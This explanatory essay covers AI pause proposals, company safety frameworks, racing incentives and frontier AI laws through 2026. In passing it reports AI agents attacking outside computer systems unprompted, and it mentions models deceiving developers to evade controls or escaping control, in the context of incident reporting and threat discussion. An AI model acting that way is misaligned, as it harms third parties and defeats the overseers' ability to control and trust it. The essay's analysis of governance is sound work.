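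Measuring computing use cannot by itself enforce a pause. The institute asked for a verifiable pause but did not say who would inspect the data centres or what would happen to a company that refused. It believed that companies would welcome a pause but that competition prevented them from stopping, and that a joint public commitment would remove this pressure. No company made such a commitment, either because they did not want a pause or because each doubted that the others would keep to one.

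*The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that freezing development at GPT-4's level would mainly give OpenAI's competitors time to catch up, and that some of the signatories worked for those competitors. The institute thought six months was too short for competitors to catch up. It was probably right, since other companies took about a year to release models that matched GPT-4. That argument would be much weaker now. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026, so a six-month pause limited to the leading companies could erase their lead.

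### What to do with the time

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, but he also maintained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the time. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

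He thinks current models are different because researchers can learn from them how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. If slowing down gained even a year or two before models became critically capable, he expects this research could greatly reduce the danger. He had changed his mind about speed because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to.

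This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it is less convincing about the rest of what the institute wanted. Officials did not need a more capable model to begin hiring inspectors, writing liability rules or deciding who could order a shutdown. Many of these jobs were still unfinished in 2026, with less time left. Amodei's reasoning also leads back to the Collingridge dilemma, because models capable enough for researchers to study deception in them are capable enough to deceive someone. Anthropic also stood to lose from a pause, since it was raising money in 2023 to train larger models.

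The fixed length was a more serious flaw. The institute acknowledged that its governance proposals would take longer than six months and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them. It also cited the biologists' moratorium as a precedent, but the biologists had stopped until they could agree on precautions, whereas a six-month pause in AI could have expired with none in place. Companies would then have resumed training with six more months of chips and ideas, and might have made up some of the delay.

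### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its next large appeal, a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. This time the institute set no fixed end date. The ban would remain until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could develop superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

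The signatories were more politically varied than those of 2023. They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign. More than 50,000 people had signed within weeks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and about 134,000 had signed by August 2026.

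Even supporters disagreed about what they were asking for. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the statement an unequivocal demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause requested in 2023. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both readings are possible because the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or the public consents. A government that wanted to comply would also have to decide how to recognise superintelligence before a company had built it.

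In an American poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The 5% figure does not support that, since someone can want regulation and still want American companies to get there first. The 64% figure is more relevant, but it measures opinion on one question, not how much people would give up for a ban.

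The statement has so far influenced debate more than development. It did not say how countries could enforce a prohibition, but researchers have drafted detailed proposals for doing so. The companies have continued developing AI. According to Amodei, AI began advancing drastically faster in the summer of 2026, as models took over more of the work of building the next ones. The more than 1,100 AI company employees who wrote to the US government that July asked for tools to pace this work, not for a prohibition.

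## Company promises to stop if safety falls behind

The open letters asked all developers to stop together. A few companies have made a narrower promise to keep building but hold back any model of theirs that becomes dangerous before they know how to make it safe. A company that kept this promise would change course without waiting for a law or a treaty. Several laws now require large developers to publish such plans, but the plans began as voluntary commitments, and each company still writes its own.

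### From a test to a decision

A frontier safety framework is a company's plan for handling extreme risks from its models. It usually has four parts: capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous; tests for whether a model has reached a threshold; the safeguards required for a model that has; and a promise to hold the model back if those safeguards are missing. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

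A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological or chemical weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The quickest tests are questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is probably safe to release with ordinary precautions, but Anthropic's models began to pass most of them. The company could then no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it revised the policy. It could not show that the risk was high either, because such tests do not measure practical help in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

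In May 2025 Anthropic decided to treat the models concerned as if they had crossed the threshold, and turned on stricter safeguards that it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include tighter security against theft of the model, and classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic changed course on incomplete evidence, at what it calls a reasonable cost. But the safeguards were available when the company needed them, so the decision did not show whether it would keep its promise to hold back if safeguards were not ready.

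Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether an assessment of the risks is adequate. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. Both must approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Employees can read the full assessment and report violations anonymously. Anthropic has to show it to an outside reviewer only if the company has removed important information from the public version and the model could compress two years of AI progress into one. In most cases, then, the people who decide whether to delay a model also run the business that would lose money from the delay.

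### Promises and exceptions

Promises like Anthropic's spread quickly. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Zhipu (the Chinese company now called Z.ai), agreed to publish their own frameworks. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the agreement contained no penalty for ignoring them. Twelve companies had frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

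Some companies also made exceptions to their promises, so a less careful competitor could affect how careful they had to be. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version had a much wider exception, which applied if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that developer.

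Outside assessors have found large gaps between what companies promised and what they could show. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was slightly above half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The scores depend on public information, so a company with good security that it never described publicly would also get zero.

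In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had specified the level of capability at which it would pause development. This omission matters more than most because, without such a level, outsiders can't tell when a company has broken its promise.

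Companies also disagreed with outsiders about what their promises covered. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the most capable models in the world, before publishing a safety report for it.

### The change of February 2026

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its new policy explains the change as a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice leads to a result that is bad for all of them. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would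 lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment before any rival had forced it to choose, because it thought the situation was likely. It also found that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else that a threshold had been crossed, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some future safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

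Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards. It also promised to publish a report on its models' overall risks every three to six months, and to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them. The goals are not binding, so if Anthropic misses one, it has to admit it but can still release its next model.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and an exception in the old policy already allowed it to continue. The old policy also gave the company a reason to conclude that it had not reached a threshold, since reaching one would have required it to stop. They prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would break. Their main worry is that, without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. A pause would also have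 shown governments, in a way that was hard to ignore, that a leading developer thought the danger was serious. Describing the risk as unacceptable in a report would have much less effect if the company released the model on the same day.

The case for honesty is good, but accepting it means accepting most of what critics of voluntary promises had argued. If Anthropic was never likely to pause, anyone who counted on the 2023 policy was less protected than they thought. The commentator Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some of them stopped giving any weight to AI companies' safety promises. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complained instead that Anthropic's policies had always concentrated on distant catastrophes rather than on the harm that existing chatbots do.

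Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May. A promise that the company can rewrite every month is hard for other people to plan around, although it is sensible to revise a policy as the evidence changes, and the company publishes what changed each time.

### Why each company goes ahead

A race between two companies can lead them to break a promise that both sincerely want to keep. Suppose companies A and B each have a model that has crossed a threshold, and neither has finished the safeguards. Each can wait until its safeguards are ready or proceed without them. The numbers in this example are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a company, counting both its profits and its own exposure to a catastrophe.

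| | B waits | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A proceeds | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by waiting. If B proceeds, A gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by waiting, since it would lose its customers and still face the danger from B's model. Proceeding is therefore better for A whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both proceed and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both waited. Neither company has to be reckless or wrong about the danger for this to happen. Even if they promised each other to wait, each would still gain by breaking the promise.

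A penalty can make waiting the best choice for both companies. If a regulator's fine takes 2 points from any company that proceeds, then proceeding alone brings 2 instead of 4, which is worse than the 3 from waiting. Proceeding alongside the other company brings −1, which is worse than the 0 from waiting. Any penalty above 1 has this effect if the regulator catches every offender. If it catches only one in four, the penalty has to be above 4.

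Verification can help even without a fine, provided the companies face the choice repeatedly. Suppose they collect these points every month, and each keeps waiting as long as it can see that the other is waiting too. A company that cheats gets 4 points in the first month. If its rival then notices and stops waiting, the cheater gets 1 point in the second month, for a total of 5, when it would have had 6 by waiting. But if the rival takes six months to notice, the cheater will by then have 6 points more than it would have had by waiting. It would take another three months to lose that advantage, and it may have won the competition before then.

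In its revised policy, Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if necessary to match its competitors' safety, but only if it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable models can make a convincing case that they have contained the risk. Such evidence would be hard to get at present. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's, could provide some of it if every leading company admitted them.

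The table also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that both companies would prefer that both wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might build it first, though he does want companies to slow down. A company that thought waiting was a mistake would wait only if it faced a penalty for not doing so, even if inspectors had confirmed that its rival was waiting.

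### How a lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster.

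A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, as long as they win safely. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is also roughly its expected payoff from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the fraction of the payoff it loses when the leader wins instead. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller, to avoid tempting the other team to overtake.

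With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can maintain complete safety. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a company's lead matters to people outside it. Anthropic promises in its revised policy that if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed to contain the risk, until it no longer believes that its lead is significant. Open-weight models are only about three months behind, so such a delay might be short.

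Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also find, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. This does not contradict the case for verification, which tells teams whether their rivals are keeping to an agreement. A team that learns how close its rival is may cut safety to get ahead, but it has less reason to if it learns that the rival is keeping to an agreement. AI companies know a lot about one another's capabilities, since they publish test scores with almost every model, but very little about whether their rivals are keeping to agreements.

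In the model, the first team to finish wins everything, safety work always slows a team down, and no government can intervene. Real companies release new AI models every few months and often overtake one another, so coming second is usually tolerable. Some safety work also improves the product, because customers want AI that follows instructions. The model's assumptions would become more realistic if recursive self-improvement gave one company a lead that nobody else could close.

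### The cost of waiting

Anthropic's filings for its public share sale in autumn 2026 suggest how much a pause would cost. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). It had also committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, and expected to spend another $150 billion to $175 billion on computing. The commitments alone equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. They are not all due at once, but Anthropic will have trouble meeting them unless it keeps growing quickly.

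*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's growth had slowed and that it had an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge. The company had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It could therefore survive a delay of several months. A longer delay would be much harder, because the company would keep paying for computing while competitors took its customers.

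Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. The company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. In the table's terms, these stakes raise the reward for proceeding alone. If that reward were 6 instead of 4, a penalty would have to exceed 3 to make waiting worthwhile. The founders will keep much of the control, so shareholders may struggle to make them hurry. But the founders can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust if employees support them, which makes the trust a weaker check.

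Anthropic warned its investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section of its filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length is weak evidence of how careful Anthropic will be. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that the two companies were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026).

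### The race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can also make companies safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He means that one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and others copy it because employees, customers and journalists reward it. The term does not refer to building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

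Some evidence supports the idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies introduced classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Governments then drew on the frameworks when they wrote laws. It is harder to say how much of this Anthropic caused. Many of the other frameworks followed the Seoul summit, where governments obtained a promise from all 16 companies at once. Amodei's account of recruitment is first-hand, but he has an interest in the conclusion, and nobody has measured the effect.

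None of the copied practices requires a company to give up its competitive position. A classifier costs some money and inconveniences a few biologists. A company that paused for a long time could lose its best researchers, who may want to work on the most advanced models, so the competition for talent that spreads classifiers may discourage pauses. Imitation can also weaken safety. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding its risk reports. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them again.

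Amodei also acknowledges that a company has more influence on the others if it is ahead of them, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has given up revenue or much of its lead at many points. Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 fits that description, since many customers would have paid for it.

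### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

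The signatories included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some want to stop advanced AI, while others want to build it as fast as possible, including Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that advocates this. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). A few signatories run or helped to found AI companies, so they have a stake in the issue.

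The accusation that Anthropic weakened its pledges is correct, but the word "quietly" is wrong, because Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length. The accusation of racing is consistent with Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. The lobbying accusation is vaguer. Constantin reports that the center accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken safety bills, while some signatories dislike safety regulation altogether. Both groups can object to "self-serving regulation" without agreeing on what the law should be.

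Amodei's November essay defends the company's overall strategy as the lesser danger, because others would build powerful AI anyway. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, attacked this defence the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He was unsure whether a company can be right to build something that threatens everyone because it expects to do so more safely than a competitor. But he argued that anyone who does this must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei could reply that his calls for legislation are an attempt to change them. Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders still avoid saying plainly how great they believe the danger is.

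In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade of any company, but no company got more than a D for existential safety. Anthropic can therefore be safer than its rivals without being safe. Mowshowitz (2026) takes roughly this view in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and thinks the verdict depends on how hard the remaining problems are. Anthropic might solve them if they mainly require care and competence, but being the best of the leading companies would not help much if they require much more than that.

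The statement urges people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power but does not specify what the company should do differently. Williams and Freund had made more practical suggestions in the spring. They proposed that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals and require board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. Each step would cost far less than a pause, and Anthropic could take both without waiting for a competitor.

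## Laws on frontier AI from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic has shown that a company can rewrite its own safety policy within a month, which it cannot do with a law. By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, but the US Congress and the British Parliament had not. Where legislators did pass laws, developers released several generations of models before those laws took effect.

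### California's two bills

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California, where most American frontier developers are based. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", including cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Developers would have had to test a model before releasing it, keep the ability to shut it down completely and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and more for repeat offences.

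The legislature passed the bill that August. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, quoted by The Hill, he objected that singling out the largest and most expensive models might make people feel safer than they were, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also feared the bill would hold back innovation.

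Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53. He signed it exactly a year after the veto. The better explanation for why he signed SB 53 but not SB 1047 is that SB 53 demands much less. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called its approach "very light-touch". The objection in the veto message can't explain the different outcomes, because SB 53 concentrates on large models even more than SB 1047 did. It has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

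The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin (2025), a law firm, explains. A large developer now has to:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model
- send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury
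- give employees who work on these risks a way to report dangers anonymously.

California's law lets each developer set its own thresholds and safeguards instead of specifying how safe a model has to be. A developer that breaks its own rules or misleads the public about them faces a penalty of up to $1 million. It may loosen those rules if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and still comply.

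Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it, after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). They removed outside audits, which would have begun in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. Instead, a state department will recommend changes once a year, and the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt them. Because the technology changes every few months, this slower process may matter as much as the smaller penalty.

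The amendments also narrowed the incidents that a developer must report. Developers must report theft of a model or loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic event, defined as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Finally, they must report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone could fall outside all of these categories. Such an incident might be a warning shot, which does limited damage but reveals that a much larger harm is possible, and legislators would need to know about warning shots to write a better law.

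### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315. All three states use the same computing and revenue thresholds and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT, concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will not build separate models for each state.

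| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audits | None | None | Every year |
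| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including on what developers must publish after an incident. The state can therefore respond to new dangers without passing another law.

The audits in Illinois are the most important addition, because officials elsewhere rely largely on what developers report about themselves. SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026, but its veto and the later cuts to SB 53 delayed the first mandatory state audits by two years.

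The penalties are small for companies of this size. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine deters a company from releasing an unsafe model only if it exceeds what the company would gain from the release, and these fines would be far smaller. Bad publicity might be a stronger deterrent, particularly for a company that uses safety as a selling point.

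### The first lawsuit

Only California's law was in force in 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge. In August the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into one of that summer's hacking incidents involving OpenAI's models. His department subpoenaed the company on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

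In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

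Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance, a doctrine that long predates AI statutes and that states have used against polluters and opioid makers. The lawsuit therefore shows that a determined official can act against an AI company with existing law, but it is weak evidence that SB 53 works. Bonta went from a formal investigation to a lawsuit in only about three months, but the courts may take years to decide the case, and OpenAI will have replaced the models concerned long before then.

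### Europe and Britain

The European Union started earlier and went further. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and since August 2025 the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, a threshold one tenth of that in the American states. The developer of such a model must also test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

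The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the developer to withdraw a model from the European market. For a company that earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue every quarter, 3% would be about $2 billion a year. A fine of that size could plausibly change whether a developer releases a model.

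In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The technical standards specifying what companies had to do to comply were not ready.

Britain has no equivalent law. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has postponed the bill. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026. In a speech published on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that a British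 bill should wait until countries have agreed on such principles.

This order makes some sense because common rules would reduce each country's fear of falling behind. But Burnham also warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, in which case talks that start in 2027 could finish too late. A country can also regulate at home while it negotiates a treaty. American rules on CFCs came before the Montreal Protocol and made American companies keener on a treaty. Britain could similarly require developers to report incidents while it negotiates with other countries.

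### Washington

In the United States, the federal government has tried harder to stop state AI laws than to replace them. Congress can override state laws (preemption), but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. On 11 December, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Eight days later, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a state AI transparency law.

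An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not passed the national standard that Trump wanted to protect. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he blamed the lack of one on members of Congress and others who were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

The administration moved faster on its own authority after Mythos Preview showed how good AI had become at hacking. In June 2026, it ordered the suspension of access to Mythos 5. That month, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei welcomed an executive order on AI as an incremental step towards a greater role for government. Executive action suits emergencies because a president can take it within days, but it is a poor basis for lasting rules because a president can revoke it just as quickly, as Trump did with Biden's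 order on AI.

The main safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. By the beginning of December, Congress had not passed it or any other frontier safety law, even though AI agents had attacked outside computer systems over the summer and the heads of several leading companies were calling for a slowdown in September. Amodei published another legislative outline on 30 November, which met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

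### How long a law takes

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, and it took effect just under 12 months later, which is quick for a legislature. In the meantime, Anthropic released Claude 4, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Google released Gemini 3. California took almost 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to get a frontier AI law into force.

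New York's RAISE Act was introduced in March 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months later. During the last nine of those months, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The legislature had passed the act before either event, but no one had to comply with it yet.

Some legal requirements still work when new models appear. A duty to report incidents, for example, applies equally well to models that nobody had imagined when the law passed. Thresholds based on computing power go out of date more easily because training keeps getting more efficient, as Altman warned the Senate in 2023. California's legislators recognised part of this problem in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that this may require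 additional legislation.

### Why legislatures are slow

Companies have spent heavily to influence these laws. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as in 2023. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

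The effects of lobbying are easier to see in what the laws contain than in when they passed. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the cuts legislators made to SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. Those cuts may have helped it pass sooner. SB 1047 would have required more, and its veto delayed a frontier AI law in California by at least a year.

Fear of losing to China also discourages legislators from regulating AI, and Trump's December order presented AI as a race that American companies had to be free to win. The fear is reasonable for a law that would keep an American model off the market for months, such as a long compulsory pause, since Chinese developers are close behind. It is a poor objection to the laws that the three states passed, because writing a safety framework or reporting an incident within 72 hours causes no such delay.

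The best reason for having waited to pass laws is uncertainty about what they should require. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day act dangerously on its own or help someone make a biological weapon, but not what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. In Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, he says, requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort of complying. A statute is much harder to revise than a company policy.

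This is the Collingridge dilemma again, and Anthropic's answer was transparency. Developers would disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, and legislators would use what they learned to write stricter rules aimed at the worst risks. Anthropic supported all three state laws for this reason. The argument for waiting is persuasive for specifying particular tests, but weaker for emergency powers, such as the power to have an escaped model shut down, because a government needs these whatever the model's capabilities turn out to be.

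### When transparency is no longer enough

By June 2026 Amodei thought governments should stop waiting to regulate frontier AI. He wrote that Mythos Preview had proved that AI models are tools of national strategic importance, that biological risks might soon follow, and that governments' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. He wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which requires a new type of aircraft to pass safety tests before airlines can fly it.

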